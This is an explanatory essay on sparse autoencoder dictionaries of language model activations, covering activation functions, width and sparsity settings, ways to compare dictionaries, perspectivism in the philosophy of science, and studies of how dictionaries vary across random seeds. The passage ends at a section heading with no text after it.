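# Sparse dictionaries of neural network activations: which settings give another valid view and which give a worse one

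## What a sparse dictionary is and which settings its maker chooses

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions used to read the internal activity of a neural network. Adding a few of these directions, each at its own strength, approximately rebuilds any one state of the network. Researchers mostly make dictionaries for language models, and they hope each entry will correspond to one thing the model represents, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a word that begins with W. They make a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the activity of the first from the list. They choose the length of the list, how many entries may be in use at once and several other settings, and each choice changes the list.

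### Activation vectors, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state at one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. You can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the main pathway carries 512 numbers per token.

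In some parts of a network, each number in such a vector is the output of a single neuron. These numbers are often hard to interpret one at a time, because the same neuron can fire for several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

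In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues explained this by proposing that a network may represent more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. They trained a tiny network to store five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were present all the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This packing, which they named superposition, causes interference, meaning that when one property is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. Interference stays low as long as few properties are present together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions,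 so large spaces can hold many properties with little overlap.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that exactly perpendicular directions also produce them if those directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that works on one token at a time) are as sparse a set of units as SAE entries, so we can't justify using a dictionary by claiming that neurons are useless as units.

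It rests more directly on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues made popular, the hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction wᵢ and strength aᵢ on some input, the activation vector is

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

with most of the strengths at zero. For the token "Canada", as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, put it, one may expect a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions without knowing any of them beforehand.

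Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which at least some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, but the strong version has counterexamples. For example, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, although Shi and colleagues note that the circle could instead come from several linear features squeezed together.

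Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment on a model that had learned the board game Othello. Simple linear classifiers trained to read off whether a square held a white or a black stone were right only 62–75% of the time. When the feature was redescribed as whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, linear classifiers on the same model's activations were right 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. An SAE returns straight directions whether or not the network's features are straight.

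### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE turns an activation vector x with n entries into a list of m numbers, and then turns that list back into an approximation of x:

z = Ex + b

f = σ(z)

x̂ = Df + c

The first two lines are the encoder. E is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and b is a list of m offsets. Together they give the pre-activations z, one for each dictionary entry. The activation function σ then sets most of these to zero, and the result is f. The third line is the decoder. D is a matrix whose m columns are the dictionary, and each column is a direction dᵢ in the original activation space. c is an offset with n entries, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Written out, x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, which is a sum of a few directions, as in the hypothesis.

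Each entry is called a latent, and it fires on an input when its fᵢ is above zero. A latent has a direction, dᵢ, and a rule for when it fires. Row i of E, the offset bᵢ and the function σ together determine that rule. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may or may not capture. The distinction matters here because whether latents are features is disputed.

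The encoder needs the nonlinearity σ to separate features that share a dimension. Shi and colleagues show that when two features share a single dimension, any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer.

To train the SAE, researchers collect activations from a large body of text and adjust E, b, D and c step by step to lower the loss

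‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation x and its rebuilt version. In the second term, S(f) measures how much the latents fire, and λ sets its weight. Lowering one term tends to raise the other, because x is easier to rebuild with more active latents. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input.

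The number m is the width, and it is normally much larger than n. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The width can overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

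### Four activation functions

ReLU, the oldest choice, keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero. This alone does not make f sparse, so its users add a penalty. They can't train directly on the number of active latents, because a count changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the L1 norm instead, which is the sum of the values in f. The L1 norm has a slope, but it also penalizes the size of each value. Suppose an activation is exactly 3 times one latent's direction, and that direction has length 1. The loss is then (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent's value is 2.5 instead of 3, even though its direction is correct. Halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would also halve the penalty without changing x̂ or making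 f sparser, so researchers fix each direction at length 1.

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the maker chooses L0 directly and needs no sparsity penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the N × k largest values across a batch of N inputs, so the number kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ, keeps pre-activations above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained it with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate slope for values close to the threshold.

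For a dictionary of four latents with pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the functions give:

| Activation function | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Number firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 for every latent | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the 0.4 is noise, someone using ReLU can remove it by lowering every offset by 1. That leaves 2.0 and 0.2, so the same two latents fire as under JumpReLU, but each is 1 too low. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a separate threshold for this reason, because it controls whether a latent fires without changing how strongly it fires.

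The effect of BatchTopK is visible only with more than one input, so suppose a second input has pre-activations 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −1.0, again with k = 1. BatchTopK keeps the two largest of the eight values, 3.0 and 1.2, so two latents fire on the first input and none on the second, which is still an average of one per input. In real use, Bussmann and colleagues found a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The low counts were concentrated on the marker that opens each text, where the activation holds little information. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, so that the result for an input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch. The four functions also rest on different assumptions about how features lie in activation space.

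### The settings

Bussmann and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small shows what a maker has to fix before training can start.

| Setting | What it controls | Values in the GPT-2 small experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Width | How many latents the dictionary has | 3,072 to 24,576 |
| Sparsity | How many latents fire on an average input (L0) | 16, 32 or 64 |
| Activation function | Which pre-activations survive, and at what strength | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU |
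| Training data | Which text supplies the activations, and so what the directions have to rebuild | One billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages |
| Site | Which layer and component of the model the activations come from | Residual stream, layer 8 |

The sparsity setting is k for TopK and BatchTopK, and the weight λ for ReLU and JumpReLU. With λ, the maker has to try different values to get the desired L0. Researchers have mostly treated any reasonably low L0 as equally good, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject this view.

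The site is a layer together with one of three components. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The attention output is what a layer adds after bringing in information from other tokens, and the MLP output is what it adds after processing each token separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries on all three components at each of three layers of the model Gemma 2 9B.

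Another input is the random seed, which sets the initial values of E and D. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, but Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the seed changes a good part of the dictionary. To show that width or data altered a dictionary, a researcher therefore has to find a larger change than a new seed would make.

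### How to compare two dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 12 in another. Researchers usually compare the latents' directions instead. The cosine similarity of two directions d and d′ is d·d′ / (‖d‖‖d′‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A common rule counts two latents as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

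Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so two latents almost never reach that 0.7 threshold by chance. But matched latents can still differ considerably, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, at which each direction accounts for only half of the other's squared length. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule than usual, calling a latent shared only if it has the same partner when they compare encoder rows as when they compare decoder columns, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

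A comparison of two dictionaries must also specify how many partners a latent may have. Paulo and Belrose pair latents one to one using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. Another method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share the same neighbour. For two dictionaries of equal width, they found that the choice hardly affects the share of matches. It must matter when the widths differ, because a dictionary of 3,000 latents can supply one-to-one partners for at most 3,000 of the latents in a dictionary of 50,000, however well the two agree. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found three latents for apostrophes in a single dictionary, one of them for cases like "we'll" and another for cases like "don't". If a smaller dictionary had one general apostrophe latent, one-to-one pairing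 could match at most one of the three to it. Nearest-neighbour matching could accept all three, and so would count this kind of feature splitting as agreement.

Latents can also be compared by when they fire. To do this, one runs both dictionaries over the same text and checks whether two latents are active on the same tokens, or how closely their strengths correlate. Latents that match in direction can still differ in when they fire. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 known features, each of which had a latent matching it in direction at a cosine above 0.90, so a comparison of directions alone would have counted all 22 as found. In a well-trained dictionary, however, 2 of those latents stayed silent whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 did.

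Similarity of firing depends on the text run through the model, and a rare latent may fire too seldom to be judged. But it works where cosine similarity cannot, for instance between sites whose activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

### When two dictionaries disagree

If two dictionaries of the same activations differ by these tests, what the difference means depends on whether there is a single correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose observe that the hope of enumerating every feature in a model presupposes such a list. If it exists, a latent found in only one dictionary is either an error there or an omission from the other, and two dictionaries that each found a different part of the list would both be correct but incomplete. Paulo and Belrose doubt that SAEs uncover such a list, and prefer to call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition". On that view,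 a mismatch alone is not evidence against either dictionary, but either could still be badly made, even if no single decomposition is the correct one.

Reconstruction error cannot show whether two different dictionaries are both right or one is worse. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 would reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having a latent for every possible point, but would reveal no structure. They add that a wider dictionary's lower error does not show that it is better, because more latents make a low error easier to reach. Judging each setting in turn therefore requires another standard.

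## What philosophers mean by a perspective

Scientists often describe one thing in ways that seem to conflict. They treat water as a continuous fluid when they calculate how it flows, and as separate particles when they calculate how a chemical spreads through it. Perspectivism, a position in the philosophy of science, holds that scientific knowledge always comes from some standpoint, and that descriptions from different standpoints can all be good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* notes that the position has no agreed definition. Its defenders disagree about what counts as a standpoint, so it is unclear whether the width of a dictionary could be one.

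### Eyes, telescopes and brain scanners

In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Giere started from colour vision. He argued that colours are not properties of objects alone, because an object's apparent colour depends on both the light coming from it and the visual system that receives the light. Creatures whose eyes respond to other wavelengths see the same world differently from us, and we have no reason to call either view wrong.

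He then extended the argument to scientific instruments. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, modern science relies on instruments for its observations, and every instrument, like an eye, responds to a limited range of inputs. For example, a telescope on the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory detected only gamma rays within a certain range of energies. Two instruments with different sensitivities therefore give two perspectives on the same object. A CAT scanner uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scanner detects gamma rays to show which parts are active, so the choice between them depends on what you want to know.

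Giere thought scientific models are selective in the same way, since a model represents only some features of its target. He called a good model similar to its target in the respects, and to the degree, that its user's purpose requires. He avoided calling it true because no model fits the world in every respect.

*Scientific Perspectivism and its foes* (Massimi, 2012) reports that Giere used an experiment by the Renaissance architect Brunelleschi to distinguish perspectivism from relativism, in which every observer has a private truth. Brunelleschi painted the Baptistery in Florence, made a hole in the painting, and looked through it from the spot where he had painted, using a mirror to compare the picture with the building. The two looked identical. Giere argued that the Baptistery is there regardless of where we stand, but that we can only look at it from some particular place.

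Massimi, who defends a form of perspectivism herself, objects that almost any realist would agree with that. Giere's account also gives us no way to tell a good instrument from a bad one. Even a telescope with a cracked mirror responds to a limited range of inputs and produces an image that depends on both the instrument and the sky.

### What a picture hides and what it distorts

Bas van Fraassen based his model of a perspective on painting rather than the eye. To draw a scene in linear perspective, a painter chooses a viewpoint, a viewing direction and a plane to draw on, and geometry determines the rest. In *Science as Representation* (2004), van Fraassen argues that such a drawing is the outcome of a measurement, and that all measurements are similar because their outcomes record how things look "from here". He developed the argument in the book *Scientific Representation* (2008).

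A picture made in this way leaves things out. If a horse is standing behind a barn, a picture that shows the barn can't also show the horse. Elgin (2010), in *Keeping things in perspective*, an exposition of the 2008 book, distinguishes two ways a picture can leave something open. A stick figure leaves open how fat its subject is because it doesn't represent body shape. A portrait of a man in a hat can't show whether he is bald because the hat covers the top of his head. Neither picture is wrong about what it leaves open. By the same reasoning, if a small dictionary has no latent for some property, it doesn't follow that the model lacks that property.

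A picture also distorts, but it does so by a rule. Suppose you stand on level ground with your eye 1.2 metres up, and draw on a sheet of glass held upright 10 centimetres in front of it. A point on the ground z metres ahead then appears 12/z centimetres below the horizon. Four posts one metre apart come out as follows:

| Post | Distance along the ground (metres) | Foot of the post in the picture (centimetres below the horizon) |
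|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |

The equal gaps on the ground have become gaps of 6, 2 and 1 in the picture. This is foreshortening, and anyone who knows the standpoint can undo it by computing z = 12/y from each position y. Even someone who does not know the standpoint can still recover something. For four points on a line, the cross-ratio is

(AC × BD) / (BC × AD)

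where AC is the distance from A to C, and so on. On the ground it is (2 × 2) / (1 × 3) = 4/3. In the picture it is (8 × 3) / (2 × 9), which is also 4/3. The cross-ratio stays the same from every standpoint, and for this reason Elgin concludes that drawings in perspective carry objective information even though each one depends on a point of view. Distortion alone is therefore no reason to reject a picture. One has to ask whether the distortion follows a known rule and how much of the scene the rule lets us recover.

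Muller (2009), in *The insidiously enchanted forrest*, a review of the 2008 book, doubts that this carries over to science, because occlusion and distortion have no obvious parallel in measurement. SAEs provide a fairly close parallel. An L1 penalty foreshortens large values. It lowers the value of a latent that fires alone by λ/2, and anyone who knows λ can add that amount back, though the correction is harder to work out when many latents overlap. The penalty also hides small values. With λ = 1, strengths of 0.4 and 0.1 both become zero, and no one can tell them apart afterwards.

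Some changes of description hide nothing. Copernicus modelled the planets with the sun at rest and Tycho Brahe with the earth at rest, and each could explain the other's model as the way things look from another place. Van Fraassen warns against calling such models perspectives, because changing the centre neither removes nor distorts any planet. Doubling the length of every direction in a dictionary and halving every strength is a change of this kind.

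In a third case, one description is richer and the other follows from it. Seen from Earth, Mercury sometimes appears to travel backwards across the sky. *Review of Bas van Fraassen. Scientific representation* (Massimi, 2009) recounts how Copernicus could derive this appearance from his account of Mercury's motion. If an account can predict what an observer elsewhere will see, we have good grounds for treating that observer's report as a view of the same planet.

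### Chakravartty's objection and Massimi's reply

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, accepts that science has perspectives but denies that much follows from this. The Mercator map shows the shapes of the continents fairly well and their relative sizes badly, and the Peters map does the reverse. This is not troubling, because the continents have shapes and sizes that do not depend on any map, and we judge both maps against those. Perspectivism becomes controversial only if it claims that facts tied to a perspective are all we can know, either because other facts are inaccessible to us or because there are none.

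His main argument against this claim is that facts that look perspectival are often ordinary facts about how a thing responds to different probes. Salt dissolves in fresh water, but not in water that is already saturated with salt. It is simpler to say that salt is disposed to dissolve under some conditions and not others than to say that it is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. Salt has this disposition whatever perspective one takes. Similarly, light produces wave-like effects in some detectors, and this remains a fact about light even for a physicist whose theory does not describe light as a classical wave. One has to choose a probe to learn such facts, but that choice does not make them depend on a perspective.

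For dictionaries, this removes much of the apparent conflict. A small dictionary with one general latent for apostrophes does not contradict a larger one with three narrower latents, because both results are facts about what a given training procedure produces from these activations. But the same is true of the results from an SAE with a bug in its code. Chakravartty's argument therefore shows that two results can be compatible, but not whether each is worth having.

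Massimi replies that the justification for a scientist's belief depends on perspective, because it rests on what else the scientist believes about instruments, theories and her own eyesight. Massimi grants that what makes the belief true, such as the charge of an electron, does not depend on anyone's perspective.

She argues that an instrument's readings alone cannot establish that it is reliable. Suppose a physicist reads a charge of −1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs off an electrometer and believes it. The physicist then notes that the reading agrees with the charge, counts this as a success, and after many such successes concludes that the electrometer is reliable. But the reading had to agree with her belief about the charge, since she took that belief from the reading, and a broken electrometer would have passed too. To know that the instrument is reliable, she has to check its wiring and calibrate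 it, which requires knowledge from other sources. Epistemologists call her original inference bootstrapping. An SAE user would make the same mistake by labeling a latent "Arabic text" from the passages on which it fires, and then citing the label as evidence that SAEs find the features a model uses.

Massimi's historical case is J. J. Thomson, who concluded in 1897 that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles. He also believed that these particles were not electrons, because the physicists around him used that word for a structure in the ether, the medium they thought filled all space. He based the first belief on careful experiments and the second partly on a speculative theory that atoms are vortices in the ether. Both fitted well with his other beliefs, and it took physicists who did not hold the ether theory to keep the first and drop the second.

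### Whether a setting can be a perspective

In later work, Massimi defines a scientific perspective as what a scientific community actually does at a particular time. It includes the claims the community makes, the equipment and theories it uses to make them, and the principles it uses to judge whether its methods are reliable. On this view, truth does not vary between perspectives. One community can assess another's claims and keep or withdraw them, as physicists did with Thomson's.

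By this definition, neither a dictionary's width nor its sparsity penalty is a perspective. A researcher who trains a dictionary of 3,072 latents and one who trains a dictionary of 24,576 share software, a theory of superposition and ideas about what makes a dictionary good, so they belong to the same practice. Researchers who study neurons directly, or who train a classifier to detect a property they chose beforehand, come closer to having a different perspective.

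On Giere's account, a setting can be a perspective. An SAE is then an instrument that its maker uses to observe a network, and changing a setting can change what it detects. This fits the site and the training data best, because they determine which activations the SAE receives. Width, sparsity and the activation function are more like a microscope's resolution, because they change how the SAE represents those activations without changing the activations themselves. Chakravartty mentions that a scanning tunnelling microscope shows details down to about 0.1 nanometres across a surface and blurs anything finer.

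Giere's account is more useful for comparing settings, because Massimi's puts them all inside one perspective and so cannot be used to tell which of them differ as two views do. But Massimi's account includes a test that a result can fail, which Giere's lacks. Under this test, a claim must hold up when checked by people who do not depend on the instrument that produced it.

### The case against a fixed list of features

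The closest debate within interpretability is about what one critique calls the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction represents one simple thing a person can understand. If both were true, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely, and someone could check whether the network is safe by reading the list. Most researchers would hesitate to defend this hypothesis if it were stated outright, but according to the critique, much work on SAEs relies on it.

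One problem is that nobody has said what makes a concept simple. "Dog" could be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". Another problem is that some of the variables in a computation have no meaning in terms of its input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and you would struggle to identify the counter by looking at the texts on which its value is high.

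A network may also represent things without storing them as features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a written rule, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system behaves. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it scored higher than the alternatives in a search through many continuations. No part of the program has to contain that reason. If a network pursued a goal in this tacit way, even a complete list of its explicit features would omit the goal.

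According to the critique, networks represent many properties as directions and an SAE's dictionary can find some of them, but finding some is not a reason to expect a complete list. Other researchers are more confident, including Peng and colleagues, who claim that atomic features exist.

Another example from the critique concerns dictionary width. A hypothetical network represents coloured shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction, with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe it, but a wider dictionary may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". As long as only one object is present, each set of latents can be translated into the other, since "red circle" is "red" plus "circle". The advantage of the nine is that only one latent has to fire instead of two.

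The six latents and the nine differ when there are two objects. A red circle and a blue square produce the same activation as a red square and a blue circle, because both activations are the sum of "red", "circle", "blue" and "square". The six latents represent exactly those four properties. The nine must represent one pair of objects or the other, but nothing in the activation determines which. So a dictionary can rebuild the activations perfectly and still make distinctions that the network does not. Whether the nine latents give another view or a worse one depends on what someone wants to learn from them. They are worse for learning how the network builds its representation.

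### Five tests

The critique of the strong feature hypothesis draws on Dennett and Wittgenstein, and nobody seems to have applied perspectivism to SAEs by name. None of the philosophers above offers a checklist either, but their arguments suggest most of one. For two dictionaries that differ in one setting, it asks:

1. **Same object:** are both dictionaries of the same thing?
2. **Repetition:** does repeating the procedure give the same result?
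3. **Translation:** can one result be translated into the other, or predicted from it?
4. **Shared standard:** do both do well by a standard that users of both accept?
5. **Own question:** is there a question that this setting answers better than the other?

The same-object test comes from van Fraassen, who points out that all the possible views of a room have to cohere before we can regard them as views of the same room. Two dictionaries that take the same activations from the same layer pass this test easily. Anyone who calls dictionaries from different layers two views has to explain what they are both views of, because they do not pass the test easily.

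None of the philosophers above proposes the repetition test, but SAEs need it because changing the random seed changes the dictionary they learn. A result that repeats is not an accident, but it may still be wrong. Massimi's broken electrometer, for example, could give the same wrong reading every day.

The translation test, which asks whether one view can be used to predict another, comes from van Fraassen's discussion of projection and of Copernicus. Two views may pass in only one direction. Someone with a plan of a farm can predict what a painter will see there, but can't tell from the painting that there is a horse behind the barn. If two results pass in either direction, they don't really disagree. Failing the test is less informative, because a doctor can't predict a PET scan from a CAT scan even though both are good images of the brain.

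The shared-standard test adapts Massimi's demand for independent checks and her view that one community can assess another's claims. The standard must not favour either setting, so reconstruction error can't be used to compare widths. A better standard is how many known features each dictionary recovers from synthetic data.

The own-question test comes from Chakravartty, who draws on a theory of explanation. Someone who asks why Willie Sutton robbed banks may want to know why he didn't live honestly, and the answer may lie in his childhood. Or they may want to know why he didn't rob shops, and the answer is that banks are where the money is. Both answers are true, but which one is right to give depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind. Chakravartty argues that questions about what a thing is like work the same way. Someone who asks what water is like has to say whether they mean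 when it flows or when something spreads through it. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary's width by the task follows the same principle.

A setting can also be wrong for a particular question. Elgin cites graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the figures for the whole university suggested discrimination against women and the figures for each department suggested otherwise. Both sets were accurate, but it was a mistake to use the university-wide figures for a question that needed the departmental ones. Similarly, a dictionary can be a good view for one purpose and an error for another, so any judgment of a setting has to specify the question.

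Two of these tests matter most. A dictionary is faulty if it does worse by the shared standard and is no better for answering any question. If it does worse by that standard but is better for answering a particular question, it is a view with a drawback, and its user has to decide whether the answer is worth it. The other three tests mostly protect against mistakes in the comparison, such as treating chance as an effect of the setting.

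Suppose a biologist looks at a slice of tissue under a microscope and changes either the magnification, the stain that colours the cells, or the alignment of a lens, one at a time.

| Test | Low or high magnification | One stain or another | Aligned or misaligned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object | Yes | Yes, if both slices come from the same tissue | Yes |
| Repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same blur each time |
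| Translation | High predicts low, if the detailed images cover the whole slice | Only in part, such as the outlines of cells | The sharp image predicts the blurred one |
| Shared standard | Both are sharp at their own scale | Both show the outlines clearly | The misaligned lens does worse on a test pattern |
| Own question | Low shows how the tissue is laid out, high shows the parts of a cell | Each colours substances that the other leaves pale | The misaligned lens has none |

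The misaligned lens passes the first three tests. Its blur is stable, and someone who knew exactly how far the lens was out of line could calculate it, just as one can calculate foreshortening. So an image isn't a perspective just because its distortion follows a rule. A painter accepts foreshortening in order to show a scene from a chosen place, but the blur gives the biologist no such benefit. The two stains are the opposite case, because both images are worth having even though neither can be fully predicted from the other.

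## The random seed and how much changes by chance

Changing the random seed changes a dictionary even when its maker's interests and assumptions stay the same, so the variation between seeds is the baseline for judging every other setting. If a new seed alone leaves a quarter of the latents without a match, and a quarter are also unmatched after a change of width, you can't attribute the mismatch to width.

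### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Under their strict matching rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. The share was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

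They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia activations. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose call these latents orphans, and many are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicts where the latent fires. Its assigned partner in another run fires on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.1.

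A shared seed can hide this variation. Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Other researchers found good matches between Gemma Scope dictionaries from neighbouring layers, but Paulo and Belrose warn that the shared seed probably helped produce them.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only two runs, you can't distinguish a latent that always recurs from one that happened to recur once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. The runs differed only in their starting values. For each latent i in one dictionary, they estimated a reappearance probability:

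pᵢ = (number of other dictionaries containing a direction with cosine ≥ 0.7 to dᵢ) / 95

The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if pᵢ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 other dictionaries) and unstable if pᵢ is at most 0.05 (a match in at most 4). Roughly half the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

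Typical labels for unstable latents are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable latents more often fire on constructions such as "so as to", or on reflexive pronouns. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 out of 100 latents into stable and unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group matters by setting some of its latents to zero. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. Zeroing the unstable latents still barely changed the reconstruction, while zeroing the smaller number of stable ones made it considerably worse. The same thing happened when they fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. So most of what a dictionary reconstructs is the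 same from run to run. But an average over all tokens is a poor measure of a latent that matters only in rare cases, so anyone who wants to study a particular latent still has to check whether it recurs in other runs.

### A region that recurs without its directions

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something that every run detects. To tell which, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable directions taken together, which is roughly the number of dimensions they spread over. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, unstable latents spread over about 450–500 dimensions, and equally large sets of stable latents spread over about 620.

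They then took the main dimensions of the unstable set in one run and found that these contained nearly as much of another run's unstable set as of the first run's own. This is weaker evidence when the region they span is large, because even a random region with half the dimensions would contain about half of any direction's squared length. A second check without this problem used a simple classifier trained to pick out unstable latents by their directions in one run. It worked almost as well on another run, although it was far from perfect in both.

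Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen in a synthetic experiment. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 crowded into a single plane, and summed eight features to make each artificial activation. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the region they covered was more similar across runs than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way, and a plane is a very simplified stand-in for the hundreds of dimensions that real unstable latents fill.

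### Other models, widths and SAE types

Unstable latents turned up in every model they tried, but their share varied a great deal:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
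| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries agree less across seeds. The Pythia row fits that, but at layer 4 of GPT-2 the wider dictionary was more stable. Researchers have no general figure for seed variation to subtract, so each experiment needs its own repeated runs.

The type of SAE matters too. The next table is for GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs.

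| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU dictionaries were the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, although it used more latents per token.

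Longer training reduces the unstable share up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction settles long before the latents do, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has reached this plateau.

### Why one study found 42% and the other 75%

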